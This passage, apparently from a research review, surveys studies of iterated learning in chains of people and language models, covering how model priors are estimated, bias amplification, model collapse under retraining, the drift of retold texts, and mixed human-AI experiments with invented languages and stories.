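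First, 80 people gave a probability for each name. The Australians gave Turnbull 47% and Shorten 35% on average. The Americans spread their probabilities almost evenly, with 28% for Turnbull, 21% for Shorten, 29% for Howard and 23% for Brown.

Another 320 people received advice before answering. They imagined being in a bar with a friend who followed Australian politics closely but had had several drinks. The friend recommended one of the four names, which the researchers had picked at random. Australians could attribute bad advice from this well-informed friend to the drinks. About 60% of the Americans took the advice, while 58% of the Australians' answers were Turnbull, largely regardless of what the friend had said.

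The researchers built the chains on a computer after the participants had answered, so no participant received another's answer. They took the name one person gave, picked at random someone who had received that name as advice, used that person's answer as the next advice, and so on. This let them choose any proportion of Australians.

In a chain of only Americans, the answers settled at 42% Brown and 30% Turnbull. Turnbull became the most common answer in the whole chain once 10% to 20% of its members were Australian. In chains that were 90% Australian, the Americans chose Turnbull 47% of the time and Brown 24%. The Australians' answers changed much less as the mix varied.

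The method is sound within limits, because each answer depended only on the advice, not on its source. But every chain reuses the same few hundred answers, which came from 196 Americans and 124 Australians. That is about 50 American and 30 Australian answers for each piece of advice. People might also react differently to a real person's opinion, or to an AI system's, than to an imaginary friend's.

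The all-American chain is also a problem, because Brown should have come out near 23%, not 42%, if the Americans had shared one prior and sampled from their posteriors. Navarro and colleagues suggest that Americans may have recognised his name from British politics. They also point out that maximising instead of sampling would exaggerate the priors, but that doesn't easily explain Brown's 42%, since the Americans had on average given both Howard and Turnbull higher probabilities than Brown. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the less responsive group dominates than it is for any exact formula.

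It is also a question of fact, and the Americans were sensible to defer because the Australians knew more about it. Someone who hears an AI system's opinion on a moral question can't so easily tell whether the system knows more than they do.

### Learning from several teachers at once

In all these chains, each learner has one teacher. People usually learn from several, which can change the outcome even when everyone has the same prior. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, simulated a very large population of sampling learners choosing between two grammars. Each utterance a learner heard could come from a different member of the previous generation.

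When each learner heard one utterance, the population settled at the prior, so a prior of 60% for one grammar led to 60% of people using it. Starting from equal shares, that grammar reached 82% when learners heard two utterances and 98% when they heard three. With three utterances, even a prior of 51% led to 98%.

This happens because each learner has to settle on a single grammar. Suppose a learner hears two utterances that fit one grammar and one that fits the other, and speakers make mistakes only 5% of the time. The evidence favours the first grammar by 19 to 1, even though the utterances that fit it outnumber the others by only two to one. Learners therefore follow the majority more often than its size would justify, and the majority grows with each generation.

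The starting point also matters here, unlike in a chain with one teacher. When learners had a 60% prior for one grammar and heard three utterances, that grammar lost if fewer than about 45% of people used it at first. If norms spread like this, the view that people or AI systems voice most often at the start could win even against a bias everyone shares.

However, this depends on learners believing that they must find one right grammar. In *Iterated Learning of Multiple Languages from Multiple Teachers*, Burkett and Griffiths (2010) let learners acquire several languages. When learners expected strongly enough that people around them spoke more than one language, their biases shaped the outcome as they do in a simple chain. Similarly, someone who expects a community to contain several moral outlooks may be less likely to mistake a narrow majority for a consensus.

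How learners choose may also matter less in more complicated populations. Dediu (2009), in *Genetic biasing through cultural transmission*, found that the sharp difference between sampling and maximising learners disappeared when there was more than one teacher and one learner, and that both behaved more like samplers. This makes it less certain that the 5% minority would still dominate almost completely among maximising learners outside a simple chain.

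A biased minority can still have an effect. Josserand, Allassonnière-Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away*, simulated networks in which most speakers had no bias and a minority preferred one variant of the language. They varied the size and shape of the network and tested both sampling and maximising learners. The minority adapted and often spoke against its preference, but the community's shared language still moved toward the minority's bias.

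## What biases do language models show when they learn from their own answers?

To predict where a chain of people and models will settle, we need to know a model's prior and how far new examples move it. Nobody writes the prior in explicitly, so researchers have to infer it from the model's answers. A chain of identical sampling learners settles at their prior, so a researcher can have the same model take every turn, wait until the starting point no longer matters, and treat the answers after that as draws from the prior.

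Zhu and Griffiths call this iterated in-context learning. A prompt gives the model some data, the model makes a prediction, and a computer uses that prediction to generate the data for the next prompt.

### Sentences from BERT

Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins had already run a similar experiment on BERT in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022). BERT is an older language model that fills in a missing word from the words on either side. The researchers blanked out a randomly chosen word in a sentence, let BERT replace it, and repeated this many times. In one chain, "food was running short" became "time was running short" and then "time was running out".

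The researchers discarded the early part of each chain and collected 5,000 sentences from the rest. Word frequencies in these sentences matched those in BERT's training text fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.75. Compared with the training text, the sentences had slightly more nouns, fewer verbs and prepositions, and slightly simpler grammar. English speakers rated BERT's short sentences about 10 points less natural than Wikipedia's on a 100-point scale. These results are about language, and BERT's prior there largely matched its training text, with a small bias toward simple phrases.

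### One run, step by step

In one of Zhu and Griffiths' tasks, GPT-4 predicts how long men live. A computer first draws a random age between 1 and 150. If it draws 90, GPT-4 predicts what age a random 90-year-old man might reach, say 94. The computer then draws a number between 1 and 94, as if someone had met this man at a random moment in his life. If it draws 31, the next prompt is about a 31-year-old, and GPT-4 might answer 79. The computer then draws the next age between 1 and 79.

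If the given age is 90, the answer must be high, but an age of 31 rules out very little, so GPT-4's answer depends mostly on what it learned about lifespans in training. The first age therefore soon stops affecting the answers.

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 predictions and estimated the prior from the final predictions. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to 1 so that GPT-4 chose words in proportion to the probabilities it gave them.

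They also had to check that the chains had settled. In a task about causes, they started chains from four different points and used a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether the numbers in one set tend to be larger than those in another. By their estimates, the causal chains settled by the seventh or eighth prediction and the lifespan chains by the second. Chains about film earnings took 11, which leaves little margin in a run of 12.

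### GPT-4's priors and people's

Psychologists had already used iterated learning to estimate people's priors for the same tasks. For lifespans, film earnings and four other everyday quantities, GPT-4's most common answers matched people's. The full distributions sometimes differed, most clearly for how long pharaohs reigned. People overestimate these reigns because they assume modern lifespans, and GPT-4's answers were more accurate.

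In the causal task, GPT-4 read how many of 16 DNA fragments had turned on without a certain protein, and how many of another 16 had turned on with it. It then predicted the results for larger samples. The resulting priors again resembled people's, including in four versions with different cover stories. But Zhu and Griffiths had only published graphs of the human results to work from, so they made all these comparisons by eye.

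They also tested whether the recovered causal prior could predict new causal judgements from GPT-4, by comparing those judgements with the predictions of Bayesian models that used different priors. When the protein turned the gene on, predictions from the recovered prior correlated at 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, against 0.85 for a flat prior, which treats every causal strength as equally likely. When the protein turned the gene off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the recovered prior had a slightly larger average error than the flat one. This is weak support for the recovered prior, since the flat prior did almost as well.

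Zhu and Griffiths then used chains to get GPT-4's predictions about future events, which it usually declined to give when asked directly. The median dates were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony. These are forecasts rather than values, and there was no human prior to compare them with. But the same method could be useful for contested moral questions that a model refuses to answer directly.

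### When a chain creates a false prior

In the coin-flip task, each prompt gave GPT-4 the results of ten flips and asked how many heads to expect in another hundred. A computer then simulated ten flips at the predicted rate for the next prompt. In most chains, the predictions gradually moved to nearly all heads or nearly all tails. Zhu and Griffiths interpreted this as GPT-4's prior and noted that chains run with people show the same pattern. Taken literally, this prior would put nearly all its probability on coins that always land on the same side.

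Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation, which is that chance can produce results that look like the effect of a strong prior. Suppose a model has no prior and just repeats the rate it sees, so its responsiveness is exactly 1. After six heads in ten flips, it predicts 60 in a hundred. The next ten flips, drawn at that rate, might include seven heads, and then it predicts 70. The rate wanders like this until all ten flips come out the same, and then it can never change. If the chains start at six heads in ten, 60% of them end at all heads and the rest at all tails.

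Cui and Yu address this by varying the starting point. Chains that reflect a real prior should end in the same distribution from every start, whereas a model that copies the rate will end in different ones. They tested six models. GPT-4o mini's results depended on the start almost exactly as expected from copying. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled around 50% heads from every start, and Llama 3.1 70B settled at lower rates.

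GPT-4o's chains ended close to 100% heads wherever they started. The model almost never predicted zero heads, so a chain could move away from all tails but not from all heads. Cui and Yu point out that this doesn't mean GPT-4o expects coins to land heads every time. So a chain can pass their test, by ending in the same distribution wherever it starts, and still be misleading about what the model expects.

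Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, so we don't know whether its coin-flip result was a false prior. We can't tell from Zhu and Griffiths' first convergence check either. They estimated that the coin chains had converged after one step, but the answers kept moving away from the middle. If they used the Mann-Whitney test here too, it could easily have missed this movement, because about as many answers rose as fell. The lifespan results look more reliable, since all six of Cui and Yu's models reached similar distributions from different starting points.

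The method could also give a wrong result for a model with a real prior if the model gives its single best estimate each time instead of sampling. Arguably, following the prompts means giving a best estimate. Suppose the prior centres on 50% heads and carries as much weight as ten flips. By an original calculation, a chain with ten flips per step would still centre on 50%, but its answers would be only about 60% as spread out as the prior. The method would then get the model's average view right but overstate its certainty.

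### Stereotypes

In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) estimated priors without running chains. They used the probabilities that three small models (Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B) assigned to each answer in a fixed list.

They began with a cipher that moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, and asked the models which of the 26 possible shifts had produced a text. The texts were random letters, so no shift was more likely than any other. All three models still favoured some shifts. The Gemma models preferred small ones, and Gemma 3 4B strongly preferred one, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of three.

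Cheng and colleagues then studied social stereotypes with questions from a test called BBQ. They kept only questions that can't be answered from the accompanying passage. For example, a passage might mention an older and a younger person, and the question might ask which one is forgetful. A model can give the stereotyped answer, give the opposite one, or say the answer is unknown. The researchers estimated a prior over these three options for each of six topics, including age, disability and religion.

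The usual BBQ score combines how often a model guesses with how often its guesses follow the stereotype, while the priors separate the two. On age, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B both had high bias scores and rarely chose "unknown", but Gemma favoured the stereotype over its opposite much more strongly than Llama did. Gemma's scores for disability and religion were similar, but for different reasons. It guessed often on disability, in both directions, while on religion it mostly chose "unknown" but leaned toward the stereotype when it did guess.

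These results are more relevant to values than the results with coins or ciphers, but the questions are about what is true of a person, not what is right. Whether the method finds a prior is also debatable. Because these questions contain no evidence for any answer, the calculation reduces to averaging the models' answer probabilities on a logarithmic scale, with a slight pull toward equal probabilities. The narrow error margins show that the researchers measured this average precisely, but the bias could still vary from question to question. The researchers also didn't test how the models combine the bias with evidence, and they say they don't assume the models are Bayesian.

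### Do models update as Bayesians do?

The convergence theorem applies only if a model's answers approximately follow Bayes' rule. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), Ren and colleagues' proof that chains of models amplify their biases requires the same condition. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives one Bayesian account of in-context learning, which treats a model's output as an inference about hidden concepts behind the prompt.

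Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this idea in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, using the fact that a Bayesian can't learn anything from data it has made up. Suppose a model sees 50 coin flips and predicts the next one. It then generates 25 more flips, each added to the prompt, and predicts again. The predicted chance of heads may rise or fall in a single run, but its average over many runs should stay the same, because the invented flips contain no new information about the coin.

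Most of the six models Falck and colleagues tested passed with 25 invented flips, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common with 100 flips. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. The team concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. They also point out that small errors accumulate over a long sequence. For example, a 1% chance of error at each step becomes a 63% chance of at least one error in 100 steps.

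*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) reports a more positive result. The language models tested often began with biased expectations about a coin but broadly followed Bayes' rule as they saw more flips. Most of the error came from the initial expectations rather than the updating.

These findings are compatible if models roughly follow Bayes' rule at first and depart from it as their own output accumulates. Iterated in-context learning avoids much of this drift because it starts a fresh prompt at every step and passes on very little data. In a long conversation, the model's earlier answers stay in the prompt, so the drift can build up. The theorem therefore probably describes iterated in-context learning better than it describes a long conversation between a person and a model.

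Several studies from 2026 found regular departures from Bayes' rule:

- In simulated trials, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found a moderate correlation between large models' probabilities and Bayesian ones. The departures persisted even when the prompt told the models to update in a Bayesian way.
- *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models overreacted to their first data. This seemed to overwrite most of the prior in one step, and later updates were closer to what they should have been.
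- In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two models judged men and women and usually gave lower probabilities than their own priors and likelihoods implied. People were inconsistent too, but their answers were too low for men and too high for women.

A chain of overreacting models could settle at a point that shows the direction of their bias but understates its strength, as with the newcomers who overrated the reliability of verdicts.

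### Wording, temperature and post-training

Changing the cover story made little visible difference to GPT-4's causal priors, but prompt wording can matter. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) applied the method to 20 newer models. The mean of GPT-4.1's prior ranged from 0.30 to 0.45 depending on how the prompt described the other player, so a model may have a different prior for each way of asking a question.

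All three teams that ran these prediction chains kept temperature at 1, so its effect on the recovered prior is unknown. A lower temperature makes a model choose its most probable answer more often, like a maximising learner, whose chain can end far from its prior. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) found in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* that when models repeatedly rewrite a text, temperature helps determine whether the sentences become more or less varied.

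There is also little evidence about the effects of post-training, in which developers train a text-predicting model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Falck and colleagues suggest that post-training may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 on their coin-flip test. That would be an effect on how models update, not on their priors. None of these teams ran the same chain on a model before and after post-training. This is a serious gap for questions about values, because developers use post-training to shape how a model behaves.

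### How far contrary examples move a model

*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) comes closest to measuring responsiveness as the earlier formula defines it. It expresses the strength of a model's prior about coin tosses as a number of observations, like the imaginary examples in the Beta priors. It also distinguishes a model that reports an estimate from one that continues the sequence of tosses.

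The last two columns of the table are original calculations based on these strengths. They assume that each side learns from ten observations per turn involving the model, and that people give a weight of 0.5 to what the model tells them.

| Model and type of answer | Strength of prior, in observations | Model's responsiveness to ten observations | Weight of model's prior in people's long-run view |
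|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, reporting | 887 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continuing | 14 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B, either | about 20 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B, reporting | 7.9 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reporting | 6.8 | 0.60 | 0.29 |

Ten coin tosses hardly change the estimate that Llama-3.1-8B reports, but they strongly affect how it continues the sequence. So a model's responsiveness can vary greatly with how it answers. If these figures applied to the norm of promise-keeping, with people starting at 80% and models at 20%, people would settle at about 50% with the least responsive model and 63% with the most responsive. But the figures come from coin tosses, and a model may hold its moral views more or less firmly than its estimates about a coin.

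Even with coin tosses, a recent run of contrary examples can move a model much further than the strength of its prior suggests. After 64 tosses, a new batch of 16 should get 20% of the weight. When continuing the sequence, Llama-3.1-8B gave the new batch 36% and Qwen3.8-27B gave it 76%.

The source of the evidence matters too. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much of a model's initial preference between two answers remained after it saw evidence. Under Bayes' rule, a model would keep all of its preference and add the evidence to it, on a logarithmic scale, but the nine models kept only 20% to 65%. Gemma-4-E4B kept 60% when the user stated the evidence and none when a software tool returned it. If other models treat moral questions this way, a search result that contradicts a model's view will influence it more than a user who makes the same claim.

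## What happens to texts and training data passed along chains of language models?

Iterated in-context learning uses a chain to measure a model's prior, but in everyday use the text itself matters. One model may summarise a report, a second may rewrite the summary for other readers, and a developer may later collect the result as training data. Some researchers have studied this process by having models with fixed weights rewrite a text in turn, and others by training models on text that earlier models produced.

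### Stories retold by ChatGPT

*Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023) reports five experiments that gave ChatGPT-3 material from earlier studies of people. The model was more likely to keep details that fitted gender stereotypes than details that did not. It also favoured social, negative and threat-related information, and ideas that conflict with ordinary biology.

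People have similar biases. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* lists transmission chains in which people favoured negative over positive information, social over non-social information, and stereotypes over details that contradict them. Acerbi and Stubbersfield conclude that such content is probably widespread in the training text. They warn that models could magnify people's taste for content that is appealing but not always informative.

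A later comparison of human and ChatGPT retellings, *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, found that the emotions in the stories stayed stable. Acerbi and Stubbersfield measured how much of the original content survived, while the later study also counted what the retellers made up and had 1,068 people rate the emotions. It suggests that people and ChatGPT may both keep negative details while adding other material that balances them. So a bias in what a model keeps doesn't always change the overall tone of what it passes on.

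### Measuring an attractor

An attractor is a kind of content toward which repeated transmission tends to move. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) developed a way to estimate an attractor's position and strength. They tested six models that are now old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Llama 3. In each chain, the model had to either rephrase a text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. They ran 100 chains of 50 steps for each model and task, starting from 20 texts written by people.

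Software scored every text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty and length. The researchers then fitted a straight line that predicts a text's score at the end of a chain from its score at the start:

final score = I + s × initial score

The attractor's position is the score that the line leaves unchanged, I / (1 − s), where I is the line's intercept and s is its slope. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. Suppose texts that start with a positivity of 0 end at 0.3 on average, and texts that start at 0.5 end at 0.4. Then I is 0.3 and s is 0.2, so the attractor is at 0.375 and has a strength of 0.8. If the strength were 1, the starting text would make no difference to the final score, and if it were 0, there would be no attractor.

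Perez and colleagues avoid assuming that models have priors, but their line has the same form as the earlier equation for responsiveness. The slope *s* is the weight that the starting text still has after 50 steps, and the attractor's position replaces the prior's average. The pull can be weak at each step. If all 50 steps in the example contributed equally, each would cover only about 3% of the remaining distance, which someone who checked a single rewriting could easily miss.

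In most cases, the scores after many steps differed in distribution from the scores after one. The ranking of models could also change. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's at the first step, but by the ninth step Llama's was much less toxic than Mistral's. A developer who tested only single answers would have picked the more toxic model for a long chain.

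Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and in most chains it quickly fell to almost zero. GPT-3.5's texts got shorter, while GPT-4o mini's got longer. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. A model that rephrases a text has to preserve its meaning, so most of the output comes from the text it received. A continuation only has to fit that text, so much more of it comes from the model's own habits. Perez and colleagues confirmed this in further chains where they varied only how much freedom the instructions gave.

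The team also compared two models before and after developers trained them to follow instructions, which the studies of priors had not done. This training seemed to strengthen the attraction for toxicity and weaken it for difficulty. It hardly changed the scores at which toxicity and positivity settled, possibly because developers had already filtered the original training text.

Fitting a straight line can hide important differences between chains. With both Llama models, positivity scores formed two separate clusters, so a single attractor position could fall between them, where there are few texts. The measures are also only loosely related to values. A norm against rudeness is a sort of value, but a polite text can defend almost any moral view.

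### A hundred retellings by a newer model

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, come closer to moral and political content. They ran 100-step chains with Gemini 3.0 Flash, usually 100 chains per text, and told the model at every step to share the important parts with the next AI agent.

One text was a made-up news report about a city renovating its libraries, and the researchers tracked 26 of its details. About nine survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, but half of the hedging phrases were gone after one step. The report shrank from 195 words to about 50. The instruction explains some of this, since it told the model to pick out the important parts, which meant leaving others out.

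Ten texts made the same points about artificial sweeteners, in tones from very tentative to absolutely sure. On a certainty scale from 0 to 10, they began between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. Shortening doesn't explain why the tentative texts became more confident and the confident ones less so, but an attractor in the middle would.

A text about data privacy contained three views, attributed to different people, and a statement that every approach had drawbacks. By the end of the chains, the texts contained an average of 0.9 of the three views, and only 59% still mentioned a trade-off. The model tended to list factors to consider instead of describing people who disagreed. Ghafouri and Ferrara counted a view as present if the text contained at least two keywords for it, so they may have missed views expressed in other words.

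When a text contained arguments for and against new housing, or for and against hosting a controversial speaker, the chains preserved both sides about equally well. They preserved more of the arguments that the researchers had classed as persuasive than of the weaker ones (25% of the content, compared with 14%), but mainly when both kinds appeared in the same text. This is evidence against a strong political drift in one model on two issues, but it doesn't rule out drift on other questions.

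The chains preserved moral emotion less well. One set began with posts in which a person announced a career change and condemned their old workplace with disgust. After 100 steps, only 4% of these posts still read mainly as disgust, while 61% read as hope and 33% as anxiety. Angry and anxious posts mostly kept their emotion until the last step, when the researchers told the model to write for a human reader. The share of anxious posts that still read as anxious then fell from 96% to 27%, and most of the rest read as hopeful. A language model assigned these labels and had to choose one of five emotions, with no neutral option, so some posts labeled hopeful may just be bland.

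Ghafouri and Ferrara also showed the original and final texts to people. Readers of the final library report answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for readers of the original. Yet people found the final versions of the sweetener texts more credible. Their support for the library project and for hosting the speaker did not differ detectably between versions. The participants' responses were not fed back into the chains.

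### Notes from one agent to the next

Even the newest models lose information when they pass on what they have learned. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 56 small text games with hidden rules. In some runs, one agent played a game eight times and remembered everything. In others, eight agents each played once and left the next a note of up to 300 characters. The designer of each game could state all its rules within that limit.

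Every model learned less in a chain of eight agents passing notes than it did as a single agent. The chain learned about as much as a single agent did in two and a half to four games. The loss ranged from 19% of what the single agent had learned, for GPT-6 Astra, to 48%, for one of the weaker models.

Liu then let each writer see the full record of all earlier games while keeping the 300-character limit. On the games with the largest losses, this recovered 70% and 82% of the loss for the two strongest models, so most of their loss there had come from writing each summary from the last one. A rule that the notes stated correctly usually survived, but a missing rule had only about a 15% chance of appearing in the next note. When working out a rule required comparing several games, the evidence from earlier games was lost before any agent could compare them.

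Liu connects this with the prediction that chains lose evidence and drift toward what learners already expect. The results support the loss of evidence better than the drift. The chains kept improving to the end because each agent also gathered new evidence by playing the game itself. The notes were about the rules of puzzles, but by analogy, an exception to a norm could disappear in the same way if people can recognise it only by comparing many cases.

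### How checking changes the end point

Ren, Guo and colleagues, in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024), add a stage to the usual account of iterated learning. Each generation goes through three:

- In *imitation*, a new model with the same prior as its predecessor learns from the predecessor's examples.
- In *interaction*, the model uses what it has learned on a task, or someone checks its output. This rules out hypotheses that fail.
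- In *transmission*, the model picks the most probable hypothesis that remains and produces examples for the next generation.

Their main result is that a long chain settles on a single hypothesis, at a peak of the prior among the hypotheses the check allows. This is how the maximising learner behaves, but with a filter added. The result can't hold for every such chain, since the newcomers who heard one verdict that matched 80% of the time kept switching between norms forever. But it leads to the useful prediction that a filter changes where a chain ends only if it rules out the hypothesis the chain would otherwise reach.

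Ren and colleagues tested this on puzzles in which a model had to work out which objects turn on a light. They planted a bias by calling one object "screen" and adding an unrelated instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. This made the models more likely to guess that the screen did not turn on the light. This guess became more common over the generations, especially when the examples gave little evidence against it.

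The researchers then had each generation check its rule against the original eight examples, using a program that applied rules correctly. With one version of GPT-3.5, the check raised the average number of examples the final rules explained from 4.8 to 7.7. The share of chains that ended with the planted bias was 80% with the check and 70% without it. The check couldn't remove the bias because rules with and without it could explain the examples equally well. Similarly, a developer who filters a model's output for factual accuracy might fail to remove a moral leaning if both sides of the question are compatible with the facts.

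A more specific filter did change the result in another test, in which models invented acronyms. The share of acronyms that were common words grew over the generations. When half of the starting examples were common words, the share reached 96% without a filter but stayed at 50% when the researchers passed on only uncommon acronyms.

These two tests used models with fixed weights. Ren and colleagues instead retrained Llama 2 7B repeatedly. In each round, Llama wrote several answers to each question, another model judged which were the most and least helpful, and the researchers trained Llama to prefer the more helpful one. Its answers kept getting longer. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed the growth without much loss of helpfulness, but a very strong preference for short answers made Llama less helpful. This procedure is close to how developers train models on preferences,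 although the trait was length and the judge was a machine.

### Ten generations of training on model output

When developers train models on text from earlier models, rare kinds of content can disappear and the output can become increasingly uniform, which researchers call model collapse. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* treats this as iterated learning and examines which parts of language disappear first. The study ran for ten generations and used LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which were both released in 2023 and are small by current standards.

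In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, which the researchers used to train the next one. They always started training from the same original model. Otherwise, changes in the weights would have built up alongside changes in the text, and the two would have been hard to tell apart. Starting from the same model also gave every learner the same prior, as the classic proof requires.

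The main measure was compositional structure, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings are also built in similar ways. With LLaMA-2-7B it began at 0.41, rose to 0.47 by the third generation, and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. This is probably because regular patterns are easier to learn and so spread at first, but continued simplification then removes distinctions the language needs. Chains of people learning made-up languages similarly lost distinctions when nothing rewarded them for keeping words distinct.

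The researchers also started from artificial text that was already very regular, to check that the early rise in structure wasn't just the model tidying up messy text. Structure rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33, close to the main chain's 0.31. They read the similar end points as a sign that the chains were converging on the models' prior. This is plausible, but they tried only two starting points, and structure in the main chain was still falling quickly between the seventh and tenth generations, so it might not have settled at 0.31.

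Keeping a random 70% of the passages in each generation made almost no difference, with structure ending at 0.33, but keeping the best 70% held it at 0.48. A larger model picked the best passages by checking whether a reader could answer questions from them, whether they contradicted themselves, and whether a summary could preserve their meaning. This filter slowed some other changes but didn't stop them. For example, the share of regular verb forms rose from 62% to 71% with the filter and to 87% without it.

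Rare constructions lost the most diversity in the unfiltered chains. The least common quarter kept 32% of its original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared after about four generations on average, and basic sentence patterns after about nine. A minority moral view might also disappear if few passages express it, but the study didn't measure views.

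The rise and fall in structure also conflicts with Ren and colleagues' account, in which a bias grows steadily. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* suggests that retraining can reorganise language in ways that learning from a prompt can't. That may be right, but the two studies also measured very different things, and neither ran the same task with both retraining and prompting.

### What a person would add

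An AI-only chain can show which direction a model moves a text and roughly how strongly, but it can't show people's prior or responsiveness. The model's influence also depends on its instructions. A model told to continue a user's argument would probably add more of its own views than one told to rephrase it, so the same model could have much more influence in one product than in another.

The direction of drift also differs between models. ChatGPT-3 favoured negative content, while Gemini softened disgust and, when writing for people, anxiety. Adding people to the chain may not correct a bias they share with the model, as with the stereotypes in Acerbi and Stubbersfield's stories. If their biases differ, people might counteract the model's changes or accept them, and chains without people can't show which.

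People may also add things that a model wouldn't. In *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, some people switched to another character's point of view, even late in a chain. Someone who retells a dispute from the other side could bring back a moral consideration that had been lost in earlier retellings.

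## What has happened when people and AI systems learned from each other in experiments?

A few research teams have put people and machines in the same experiment. They used invented words, short stories, puzzles and pictures of faces, so none of these results is directly about values. The results do show which side adapted more to the other, and this varied a lot between experiments.

### Invented languages

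*Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of people's inductive biases with a model's. As in the earlier "alien" language experiments, the researchers began with 27 pictures, which varied in shape, colour and number, and gave each a random label such as "watopo". Players learned 15 of the labels and then played a game in pairs. One player typed a label for a picture, and the other had to pick that picture out of four. Each pair played four rounds of 30 turns, swapping roles as they went. Afterwards the players labelled all 27 pictures, including 12 they hadn't studied.

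Fifteen pairs of people played the game, and another 15 people each played with Llama 3 70B. For comparison, the researchers used 15 pairs of models from their earlier study, *Searching for Structure* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef, 2024). Llama learned in context, from a list of pictures and labels that the researchers' program updated during the game. The researchers told people that their partner was human, and nine of the 15 who played with Llama believed it.

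Pairs of people improved from 52% of pictures correct in the first round to 80% in the last. Pairs of models coordinated in the first round but didn't improve after that. Pairs of one person and one model finished lowest, at 66%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

The languages also differed. Pairs of models often used one label for several pictures, so only 62% of their labels were unique, compared with 84% for pairs of people. The models' labels were also longer, and their parts followed a stricter order. On all three features, the mixed pairs' languages were closer to the human ones.

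Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that Llama was the more flexible partner and that people's preferences for short, varied labels had the most influence on the languages. The earlier formula would predict this if Llama was more responsive than the people it played with, but the resemblance has two other possible explanations. People produced about half the labels in the mixed games, so the results would look partly human even if Llama had learned nothing from them. The mixed pairs also may not have finished agreeing on a language, and two players who never settle on a common word will also use many different labels in many different orders.

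The experiment also stopped after one pair. In the 2024 study, the researchers passed languages from one generation of models to the next, which made the languages easier to learn but sometimes left them with too few distinct words. Neither study passed a mixed pair's language on to new learners, so we don't know whether its human features would last.

### Stories in a mixed network

In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) arranged writers in a five-by-five grid. Every place on the grid started with the same short story, in which a man called John thinks he has lost his key, then hears his cat playing with it behind the front door. At each of 25 steps, a new writer at each place picked a story from a neighbouring place, elaborated on it, and left the result for the next step. One network consisted of 625 people, one used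 only GPT-4o, and one mixed the two. The researchers planned for equal numbers in the mixed network, but their totals imply 254 people and 371 turns by GPT-4o.

Other people then rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. Stories from the AI-only network averaged 3.57, those from the human-only network 2.48, and those from the mixed network 2.33. The mixed network's ratings rose over time, but the human-only network's didn't.

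The results differed for diversity, which the researchers measured by how little the stories' wording overlapped. The AI-only network's stories were the most varied at first but gradually became more alike. The mixed network's stories began with about as little variety as the human-only network's, but steadily became more varied and ended as the most varied of the three.

People kept John, the cat and the keys in their stories until the end, while GPT-4o dropped most of the original story and tended to move toward the same themes, with words such as "cosmic" and "celestial". When GPT-4o worked alone, it built each new story on one that already had those themes. In the mixed network, people kept returning to the original characters, which gave GPT-4o more varied material. Shiiku and colleagues describe this as a balance between stability and novelty. People also picked up some of GPT-4o's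 vocabulary, and their stories in the mixed network fell between the two extremes.

Part of the gain in diversity may need no such explanation, since a collection with two kinds of story is more varied than a collection with one. But this can't be the whole reason, because the mixed network had both kinds of writer from the start and was not especially varied then. A more serious problem is that each condition had only one network (25 places and 25 steps make 625 contributions), so one unusual story that happened to spread early could have affected everything after it.

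### Where in the chain a person works

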